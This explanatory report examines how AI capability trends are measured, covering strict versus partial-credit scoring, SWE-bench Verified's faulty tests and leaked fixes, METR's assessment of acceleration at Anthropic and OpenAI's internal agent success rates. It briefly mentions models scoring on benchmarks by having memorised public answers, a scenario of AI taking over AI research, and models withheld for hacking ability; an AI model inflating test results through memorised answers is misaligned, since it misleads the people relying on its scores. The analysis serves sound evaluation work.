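Li and colleagues built their 842 tasks from "skills", files of instructions that teach an agent a procedure. Eight models worked in the same scaffold. OpenAI's GPT models were not among them, because GPT-5.5 had helped write the tasks and might have favoured its relatives. A language model judged the finished work, with and without access to the skill, and also whether the agent had followed the skill's steps. Under strict scoring, one unmet requirement fails the task:

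| What the judge scored | Correlation with release date | Share of variation | Slope, points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work, with the skill | 0.536 | 29% | 1.82 |
| Finished work, without it | 0.502 | 25% | 0.96 |
| Following the steps | 0.574 | 33% | 2.08 |

The third column, the square of the second, is the share of the differences between models' scores that a straight-line fit to release date accounts for. At least two thirds of the differences therefore have other causes. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but scored 18.4% on finished work with the skill, against Sonnet's 28.5%.

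Eight models is also a small sample. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.536 in the top row runs from −0.27 to 0.90. When models get partial credit for each requirement they meet, all three correlations rise above 0.68, so release date accounts for at least 46% of the variation in scores.

A low share doesn't mean slow progress. Write b for the slope, V for the variance of the release dates and S for the scatter around the line. The share is then

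r² = b²V/(b²V + S).

For finished work with the skill, r² is 0.29, so the variance explained by release date (b²V) is about 0.4 times the variance left unexplained (S). If the same slope and scatter held over twice the range of dates, V would be four times as large and r² would rise to 0.62, even though models were improving at the same pace.

This helps explain why studies that cover a longer period attribute more of the variation in scores to release date. The attack-detection models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, and their correlation of 0.75 means that date accounted for 56% of the variation. Krakauer, whose models span several years, found that date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on academic tests. *One Capability or Many* (2026), which covers economic benchmarks with 96 models and settings, found that date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor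 behind the scores.

Any two tests on which newer models do better will correlate, whatever skills they measure, so release dates can also make two benchmarks appear to measure the same thing. Krishnan and colleagues report that their benchmark's scores have a rank correlation of 0.90 with GDPval's across five models and 0.92 with GDPval-AA's across eleven, which could partly reflect release dates. Removing the effect of date from both sets of scores is a fairer check. When Krakauer did this for five academic tests, the average correlation between them fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. In *One Capability or Many*, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Most of the agreement is therefore not due to date, and a model that beats the expected score for its date on one test tends to do so on others.

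### Following one developer

Comparing successive models from one company removes the differences between companies, which are a large source of scatter. Bulut and colleagues, at Microsoft, gave eleven OpenAI models descriptions of 92 detections already in use and scored the code they wrote from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the human version. Models from mid-2024 scored below 0.35, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored above 0.57. The researchers never ran the code, so a detection that worked equally well but looked different would have lost points.

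GPT-5.1 came out three months after GPT-5 and did no better. Its best score across several effort settings was 0.575, against 0.578 for GPT-5. GPT-5 led at medium effort (0.578 to 0.547), and GPT-5.1 led at high effort (0.575 to 0.545). Bulut and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to OpenAI's focus on speed and cost for GPT-5.1. Plotting each model's best setting also makes the trend slightly too steep, because most of the newer reasoning models had three settings to choose from while the oldest models had one.

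Patel and colleagues ran four OpenAI models on 615 questions from 238 business school cases. A typical question asks the model to value a luxury carmaker or advise a hospital on a promotion. Each model read the case and wrote one answer, which a language model graded against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. With partial credit, GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.9%, GPT-4.1 80.7%, GPT-5 84.9% and GPT-5.4 87.2%.

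Most of that gain came early. In the seven months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the partial-credit score rose by 2.3 points and the share of complete answers by 1.1 points. Between the same two models, the win-or-tie rate on GDPval more than doubled. Better tools probably contributed to that increase, but they make no difference to the text-only business cases. One company's measured progress over the same period can therefore vary widely with the type of work tested.

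Anthropic's models show the same contrast. Claude Fable 5 nearly doubled the record on the Remote Labor Index in June 2026, but on the business cases it scored 88.0%, about the same as the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 (88.4%). Patel and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had concentrated on software engineering. The top scores were getting close to the maximum but could still rise somewhat, since taking the best of three leading models' answers to each question gives 92.8%.

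On the occupational questions, which have six options each, OpenAI's models also improved unevenly. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 33.3%, GPT-4o 43.5%, o3 51.7%, GPT-5.2 52.8% and GPT-5.4 60.3%. The score rose 1.1 points in the roughly eight months between o3 and GPT-5.2, then 7.5 points in the three months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Krishnan and colleagues warn that release date is "a coarse proxy for model generation, not a causal variable". They suspect that some of the gain comes from extra training on professional material, which can't be separated from other improvements using release date alone. The models answered from memory. When the researchers added web search, the strongest models reached 78% to 80%, a gain of about 18 points. This is slightly larger than GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4o, a model 22 months older.

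### Partial credit or complete answers

The business cases also show how much the scoring rule affects the apparent pace. A complete answer meets every item on the checklist. Here are the same answers from the oldest and newest OpenAI models under both rules:

| | Partial credit | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gain in points | 23.3 | 34.4 |
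| Growth in the score | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.35 | 1.79 |
| Reduction in the shortfall from 100% | 65% | 40% |

Progress looks faster under the complete-answer rule by every measure except the proportional reduction in failures. GPT-5.4 reduced missing items by nearly two thirds but incomplete answers by only two fifths.

The rules give different results because a model that meets each of k requirements (such as APEX-Agents' criteria) independently with probability q passes the whole task with probability qᵏ. A one-point rise in q therefore raises the pass rate by about k·qᵏ⁻¹ points.

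| Requirements met | Tasks passed, 4 requirements each | Tasks passed, 10 requirements each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 3% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |

When a task has ten requirements, a rise in partial credit from 50% to 70% barely changes the strict score, but a rise from 70% to 90% increases it by 32 points. A reader who sees only the strict scores might conclude that there had been a breakthrough, although partial credit rose by the same amount both times.

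The slopes in Li and colleagues' data fit this pattern. Their checklists for finished work have a median of eight items. With the skill, models met 79% of requirements on average, and the partial-credit slope was 1.32 points a month. The formula predicts a strict slope 1.5 times as steep, or 2.0, and the measured slope was 1.82. Without the skill, models met 73%, and the formula predicts a strict slope of 0.97, slightly below the partial-credit slope of 1.14. The measured strict slope was 0.96. The close match is partly luck, because real failures cluster and the formula gets the scores themselves wrong. For example, it predicts 29% for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 40.9%.

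Longer checklists also widen the gap between models. Opus 4.8 led Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, by 22 points on tasks with up to five requirements and by 34 points on tasks with ten or more. A benchmark designer can therefore make a trend steeper by splitting the same expectations into more items.

The choice of judge can also change the gap between models' scores. On a sample of 50 tasks, Li and colleagues replaced their GPT-5.5 judge with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was stricter. Opus 4.8's strict score fell from 52% to 30% and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 20% to 8%, narrowing the gap between them from 32 points to 22. In log-odds, the gap hardly changed, going from 1.5 to 1.6, which is a good reason to use log-odds when judges differ.

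Whether strict scoring or partial credit is better depends on how the work will be used. If one skipped safety check means a person has to redo the job, the strict score is closer to what an employer needs to know. Partial credit is more informative for a first draft that somebody will edit. Patel and colleagues also point out that even a strong answer to an open-ended question may leave out something on the instructor's list.

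### A trend made of current models

Wu and colleagues put each of 18 models in a small team where one teammate is scripted to cause trouble, such as by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or falling silent after an insult. They count only tasks the model can solve alone, so that a failure reflects its teamwork. The best score to date rises from 19.1 in August 2025 to 82.2 in October 2026, or 4.5 points a month.

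That slope is almost certainly too steep, because 13 of the 18 models came out in September or October 2026 and the line starts with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight (freely downloadable) model with the lowest score of the 18. GPT-5 came out the same week as gpt-oss-120b and was much stronger on most benchmarks, but this study used it only as a judge. If the best model of August 2025 had scored a hypothetical 50, the slope would be 2.3 points a month.

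Missing models also distort the summer results. Kimi K3 holds the record in July 2026 with 45.9, but the plot omits Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were already available. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, scored 65.3. Much of the 36-point jump from July to October may therefore come from the researchers' choice of models. Wu and colleagues warn that the line shows when the tested models came out and "not the history of the field".

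The slope of a line through all 18 models would depend largely on the five older ones, because the 13 autumn models were released within two months of each other, too close together to show much about change over time. Scores also differ widely between models of the same generation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.0, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 51.7.

Differences in effort also make the line steeper. Each dot shows a model at its best setting, but the researchers ran only six models at high effort. Gemini 4 Argon's plotted score of 82.2 came from high effort, and it scored 76.6 at its default setting. The line starts with a model run at its provider's lightest setting and ends with one given extra computation.

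### SWE-bench Verified near its ceiling

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, has a longer history than these benchmarks. Each fix is checked with the software project's own tests. Kaliaperumal fitted a line to the log-odds of 14 scores against release date, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49% in October 2024 to Claude Opus 5's 97% in July 2026. The odds of success grew about 5.8-fold a year, doubling every 4.7 months, and release date accounts for 78% of the variation.

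Growth was very uneven around that average. The odds grew at a rate of only 1.6-fold a year between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (72.5%) and Claude Opus 4.5 that November (76.8%), but at about a thousandfold a year between GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (85.1%) and Opus 5 in July. Some of the late jump may come from a change of source, since GPT-5.5's score comes from OpenAI and the July scores come from an independent tester.

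The log-odds scale also exaggerates small differences near 100%. Opus 5 scores 97.0%, leaving 15 tasks unsolved, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.2%, leaving 19. That four-task difference equals 1.7 months of progress at the fitted rate, but near 50% it would equal about a week. Another year at that rate would leave fewer than three tasks unsolved, too few to measure further progress.

Many of the tasks are also faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. One of them, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one problem but tests the fixes for three, so an agent that does exactly what the description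 asks will fail.

An agent that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. A plateau near 81% therefore looked like the ceiling, but by July several models had scored above 95%. Unless someone had repaired the tests, Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. It could have done so by guessing what the tests checked for or by having seen the answers. The second explanation is plausible because the fixes are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original human fixes. Claude Fable 5's much lower score on Mercor's newly written tasks also supports the second explanation.

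Flaws and leaks distort the trend in opposite directions. Faulty tests hold scores down, which flattens the line as models approach the highest score they can reach without leaked fixes. Leaked fixes push scores up, which steepens the line if newer models were trained on more of them or memorized them better. Nobody has measured both effects over time, so the 5.8-fold figure describes growth in the odds of passing these tests, and repair skill could have grown faster or slower.

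SWE-bench Verified also doesn't show large differences between models that score near its maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Fable 5 by 1.2 points on that benchmark but trails it by 15.4 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

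## Anthropic's unreleased models: release date against completion date

The trends so far use each model's release date. But a company can finish a model and keep it unreleased for months, give it to a few partners first, or release a weaker model in the meantime. Anthropic did all three in 2026. METR examined the company's unreleased models that autumn and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. The evidence from public models alone is much weaker.

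### One model, several dates

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. The public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then suspended access to it and later restored access. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release.

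The choice among these dates greatly changes the apparent pace. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the gain from Mythos Preview at about 8 points in two months. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February, and the company's trend up to then was 13.6 points a year. Here is the same 8-point gain with three different dates:

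| Date given to the gain | Days after Opus 4.6 | Points a year | Relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March (during METR's test month) | 38 | 77 | 5.6 times |
| 7 April (restricted preview) | 61 | 48 | 3.5 times |
| 9 June (public release of Fable 5) | 124 | 24 | 1.7 times |

The last row assumes that Fable 5 was no better than the April preview. Fable 5 was a separate model and may have been better, in which case the public's gain was larger. Even so, much of the difference between a sudden leap and a moderate speed-up depends on whose access counts.

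The date also affects which models set records. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public after Claude Mythos Preview, although Opus 4.7 was weaker. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the earlier trend line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 counts as a frontier release on a plot of publicly available models, but not on one that includes previews.

Other companies also have models that the public can't use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

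### How a changing delay bends the trend

A change in the delay between completion and release distorts the slope of the public trend. Take an invented developer whose finished models improve by exactly one index point a month:

| Model | Training ends (month) | Delay in months | Release (month) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 10 | 104 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 14 | 108 |
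| D | 12 | 4 | 16 | 112 |
| E | 16 | 2 | 18 | 116 |
| F | 20 | 2 | 22 | 120 |

The released models gain 8 points in the 8 months from A to C, then another 8 points in the 4 months from C to E. The developer had only shortened the delay between completing and releasing its models, but someone looking at the plot in month 18 would conclude that the rate of progress had doubled. After E, the public trend returns to 1 point a month, which could look like a slowdown.

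The general rule is

apparent pace = true pace × (time between completions ÷ time between releases).

A lengthening delay makes progress look slower. If the delay had grown from 2 months for C to 6 months for E, the two releases would have been 12 months apart, and the apparent pace would have fallen by a third.

A shrinking delay can speed up the public trend only temporarily, because a developer can't release a model before finishing it. In the example, eliminating the six-month delay would add at most 6 points to the public score.

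For a shorter delay between completion and release to make a year of Anthropic's progress look 1.9 times as fast by itself, models released 12 months apart would have to have finished training almost 23 months apart. The delay would have had to shrink by nearly 11 months, which seems implausible for a company that was releasing major models every few months in 2025. A shorter delay could still explain a small part of the speed-up.

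### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing use, and surveys of its staff. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

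On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found about as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

After considering all the evidence, most of the researchers on METR's project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This estimate is a judgement about the company's pace and covers only well-specified tasks, while the 1.9 is a ratio of two fitted slopes.

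Three unreleased models extended the index series. According to The Indian Express, METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes them as better than any model the public had seen.

On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5's score from June was still the highest on 1 September, although Anthropic had finished Model 2 by the end of July. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 while Model 2 remained unreleased. It is unclear from the codenames whether any of the three codenamed models became Fable 5.2, which came out four days after METR's report.

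METR's speed-up estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it announced on 7 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its figure included newer models still awaiting release.

If the earlier pace was 13.6 index points a year, a 1.7-fold speed-up gives 23 points over the following year and a 1.9-fold speed-up gives 26. Adding the newest models therefore raised the end of the fitted line by less than 3 points, or about ten weeks of progress at the earlier pace. The 1.7-fold estimate is also well within METR's interval. The newest models make a speed-up more believable, but they don't establish that the pace was still rising in October.

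The measured speed-up of 1.9 could be too high if the plot mixes two kinds of date. Suppose it shows released models at their release dates, two months after they were finished, and unreleased models at their completion dates. Progress that took 14 months would then appear to have taken 12, and the true speed-up would be about 1.6. Dating every model by when its training ended would avoid this problem.

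### A single jump or a steeper line

A rival explanation is that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and Anthropic's pace was otherwise unchanged. It was larger than the Opus models, and larger models usually score higher. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued in April that the model was unsurprising given its size and the elapsed time, although Anthropic's ability to train such a large model was itself a break with the past.

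The public scores up to that spring fit this explanation well. Anthropic's earlier records lay close to one straight line, Mythos Preview was far above it, and Opus 4.7, which came out afterwards, was back near it. In a fit that allows only a change of slope, the jump shows up as faster growth. The result also depends on where the bend is. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives slope ratios of 1.86 and 4.28 for two positions of the bend.

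Later models can separate the two explanations. After a single jump, new models should stay about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview was. If the pace itself has risen, they should keep moving further away from it. Here is how far above the old line the best model should be, assuming an earlier pace of 13.6 points a year and a change of slope on 1 October 2025:

| Date | Single jump in April | No jump, 1.9 times the pace | Smaller jump, 1.4 times the pace |
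|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 5.8 points | 6.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 15 July 2026 | 5.8 points | 9.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 1 October 2026 | 5.8 points | 12.2 points | 8.4 points |

In April, the three predictions are almost identical. By October, the single-jump and 1.9-fold-pace predictions differ by more than 6 points, which is more than Mythos Preview's lead over the old line. The three unreleased models all finished training between July and October, so they are valuable evidence.

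Mowshowitz considers the single-jump explanation valid for the public models but untenable once the unreleased ones are plotted. Rodriguez describes a more moderate case for a jump, made by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord allows for a one-off gain from the much larger training run behind Mythos and finds that progress still became about 1.4 times as fast. The unreleased models are therefore strong evidence against a jump with no lasting change of pace, but it remains unclear how much of the 1.9 came from the jump.

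Ord's figure of 1.4 lies below the index's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this doesn't rule it out. The interval accounts for random error in the scores, but not for the possibility that the fit should have included a jump as well as a change of slope. METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 includes Ord's figure. METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models, and nearly every version gave a speed-up of about two. These checks reduce the concern that individual scores drive the result, but they address Ord's objection only if they also allowed for a jump.

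Epoch AI fitted two separate lines in its study of reasoning models to allow for a jump. Doing the same for Anthropic would require estimating a new height and slope from the few models since Mythos Preview. One more large training run among them could then look like a lasting change in the rate of progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a company can put a larger share of the same total compute into one run.

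Other measures suggest that the jump was smaller than it looked on Anthropic's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two. He expected that an equal jump on METR's software tasks would let it complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam puts its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes at that rate, at four hours. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that shortfall is worth about two months of progress. But METR's measurements of this model were unreliable.

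Naam also placed Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's scale, where he found a break in Anthropic's trend but none in the trend for all companies. Claude models had scored below OpenAI's for some time, and Mythos Preview put them narrowly ahead. METR accepts that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with its rivals', perhaps because the company was catching up or had tuned its models less closely to the tests. A company that is catching up does improve faster, but it can't be expected to keep that pace once it leads. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found.

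### The earlier period and the choice of tasks

METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one. If a more typical pace for those years were 20% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6 with the same recent scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an industry-wide acceleration to April 2024, so a baseline that starts in 2023 includes some of the slower months before it.

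Anthropic's index also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR is unsure how far the speed-up extends to broader, less clearly defined tasks. According to hugobowne's notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so a score on one index can't be converted into a score on the other.

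The index may also miss real progress. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of METR's report, includes the warning that the index's growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, Rodriguez notes that improvement in benchmark scores had not sped up much, even though AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A benchmark can't measure such progress if its hardest question is easier than the problems the models are solving.

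### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, leaving mainly the index result. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR's researchers say the removed evidence made them take a twofold speed-up more seriously.

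So Ord's objection may be right about the index without refuting METR's conclusion. Outsiders can't tell, because they can't see the other evidence for that conclusion. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

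The missing evidence makes the cause of the speed-up even harder to judge than its size. METR estimates that about 80% of the speed-up now comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Staff polls also suggested that AI contributed a lot, but they were weak evidence. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated that figure with great caution because people answered quickly and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Anthropic had attributed the advance behind Mythos Preview to human researchers, and METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. If METR's estimate is right, AI's share must therefore have grown during 2026.

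The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. The company planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it reached that threshold. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, while METR's calculation from its internal scores gave 1.97, according to Rodriguez. The index alone is too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed it, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

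## OpenAI's research tasks: benchmark gains compared with daily work

The benchmarks covered so far use tasks chosen for testing. OpenAI has also measured how often its coding agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

In OpenAI's data, agents perform far below their benchmark level, but their success rate on tasks of several hours rose about as fast as expected from METR's benchmark trend. The writer Ramez Naam argues that data like these prove the popular benchmark charts badly wrong about both what agents can do and how fast they are improving. The rise in success rate on these longer tasks is evidence against his claim about the speed of improvement.

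### How OpenAI scores its researchers' requests

OpenAI has published two reports with the main title *Research acceleration*, and the one from September 2026 explains the method. An AI agent reviews researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would have needed. These times are estimates, whereas METR measures many of its times by paying people to do the tasks. OpenAI excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

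OpenAI dates each result by when the agent did the work, so each point combines all the models and scaffolds in use at the time. A new model raises the success rate only as researchers start using it, and they can't always start immediately. In August, for example, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities.

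The November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), counts only tasks that agents completed on their own. It reports a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, in addition to the rise on two-to-four-hour tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI had updated its method, so the September description may not apply in every detail. The gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since both would be about 2.5 standard errors or more even if each rate came from only 50 independent sessions.

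The unaided rate is the right one to compare with METR's benchmark, because METR's agents also work without help. But it excludes work that agents complete with human help, which is much of what they are useful for. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. The rates below, from August to October, come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rates cover broad categories and others cover a single kind of task, so they may overlap.

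| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models) | 25% |

Human time is also harder to define for some of these tasks. Monitoring a training run, for example, can take a person hours, but much of that time is spent waiting.

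### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam combines OpenAI's two reports with a similar chart that Google published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He estimates agents' 80% horizon at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

Naam then compares these horizons with the ones that benchmarks imply. He gets the benchmark horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, counting about five points as one doubling of the horizon. They are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, predicted task lengths more than 100 times those in the real data. Its authors have since revised their forecasts. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more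 slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives good reasons to expect such a gap, quoting METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a scarce resource, and seldom carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. Launching a large training run can involve all three difficulties, which may be why agents succeed at it less than half as often as they do at monitoring one.

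Google's conclusions are consistent with Naam's. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components are automated with people still involved. But Naam notes that Google's chart covers only one period, so it can support his claim about the level of performance but not his claim about growth.

That distinction matters because a gap in level, however large, only delays the progress extrapolated from the charts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth would close such gaps. Hanania uses Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had extrapolated METR's and Epoch AI's trends to short timelines. Hanania's answer depends less on the size of the gap than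 on whether agents are improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks.

### Fast and slow growth in the same data

METR's formula can turn OpenAI's published rates into rough horizons. It assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount, β, each time a task doubles in length. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of OpenAI's two time bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart, so β is the difference between their log-odds. In March that was −1.21 − (−1.90) = 0.69. In October it was −0.16 − (−0.62) = 0.46. Extending each line to 50% and 80% success gives this:

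| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four success rates imply fast growth at one threshold and very slow growth at the other. The agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and barely changed the 80% horizon.

The 80% figures are shaky because they come from extending the line far below two hours. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since his includes an adjustment that this calculation lacks. If each rate is based on only 50 sessions, the minimum, the flattening could easily be chance. Still, the table shows how Naam can find slow growth in a series where success rates on long tasks at least doubled.

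A more direct test stays within the time bands that OpenAI measured. If horizons double every 3.6 months, seven months brings 1.9 doublings. METR's earlier agents had a β of about 0.6, so the log-odds of success on tasks of a given length should rise by about 1.17. Starting from the March rates, that predicts:

| Estimated human time | March | Predicted for October | OpenAI's October rate |
|---|---|---|---|
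| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 49% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 32% | 35% |

The predictions are each off by 3 points, in opposite directions. OpenAI's models were also improving at about this rate on benchmarks in general. TechRadar reports that the company's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, that is a doubling every 3.7 months.

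This is the best evidence in either report that a benchmark trend carried over to daily work. For tasks of two to eight hours, it contradicts Naam's claim of much slower growth, though he may well be right about short tasks and high reliability. An employer who wanted to hand over small jobs without checking them would have noticed little improvement between March and October, but one willing to check the work and discard failures could have handed over much longer jobs by October.

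### Why the gap in level depends on the threshold

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 10% of requests fail because a tool breaks or the instructions make no sense. An agent then has to succeed on 89% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, that cuts its 80% horizon by more than half, but its 50% horizon by only about a fifth. The AI judge has a similar effect if it wrongly fails good work. Better models can't remove these failures, so the failures would also slow the growth of the 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with much of this, and he reports that the uncertainty about its size doesn't change his conclusions.

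Both of his figures also lie between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that the length of METR's tasks barely affected how hard they were for AI. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, an error of a few points in the success rate could change the 80% horizon several-fold. That possibility makes the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps less certain. It also makes the horizon's slow growth more surprising, because even a small improvement in the success rate should have lengthened it a great deal. One possible explanation is that some failures have nothing to do with task length.

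The benchmark figure is uncertain too. The 33-fold gap is between 16 minutes and a benchmark horizon of almost 9 hours, which comes from converting index scores. METR's longest measured 50% horizon is 27 hours. Its 80% horizons have typically been about a fifth as long, which would make the corresponding 80% horizon 5.4 hours and reduce the gap to 20-fold.

At 50% success, the rough estimate for OpenAI is 2.2 hours, about one twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Differences in how the two define human time could explain the whole gap. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and on METR's own software such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, one would expect a 12-fold gap even between equally able agents. If they assume a newcomer, most of the gap is real. Errors in estimating human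 time mainly affect the level, not the growth rate, as ErnestScribbler found for METR's data.

METR's November update came out too early to be a reply to Naam, and he credits it with trying to narrow the gap between tests and real work. Forecasters had also expected some gap. Naam acknowledges that the estimates allowed for experts being up to ten times as fast as METR's human testers, and that *AI 2027* had warned about the difference. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* had asked why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do most hour-long tasks. The forecasters' best answer to Naam is therefore that they only needed test scores and performance on real work to rise together, not to match, and both rose on OpenAI's longer tasks between March and October.

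### What researchers chose to delegate

That answer depends on two-to-four-hour tasks in October being as hard for an agent as those in March. A benchmark can keep its tasks fixed, but OpenAI's researchers choose each day which tasks to give agents. The company warns that changes in those choices could explain some of the rise.

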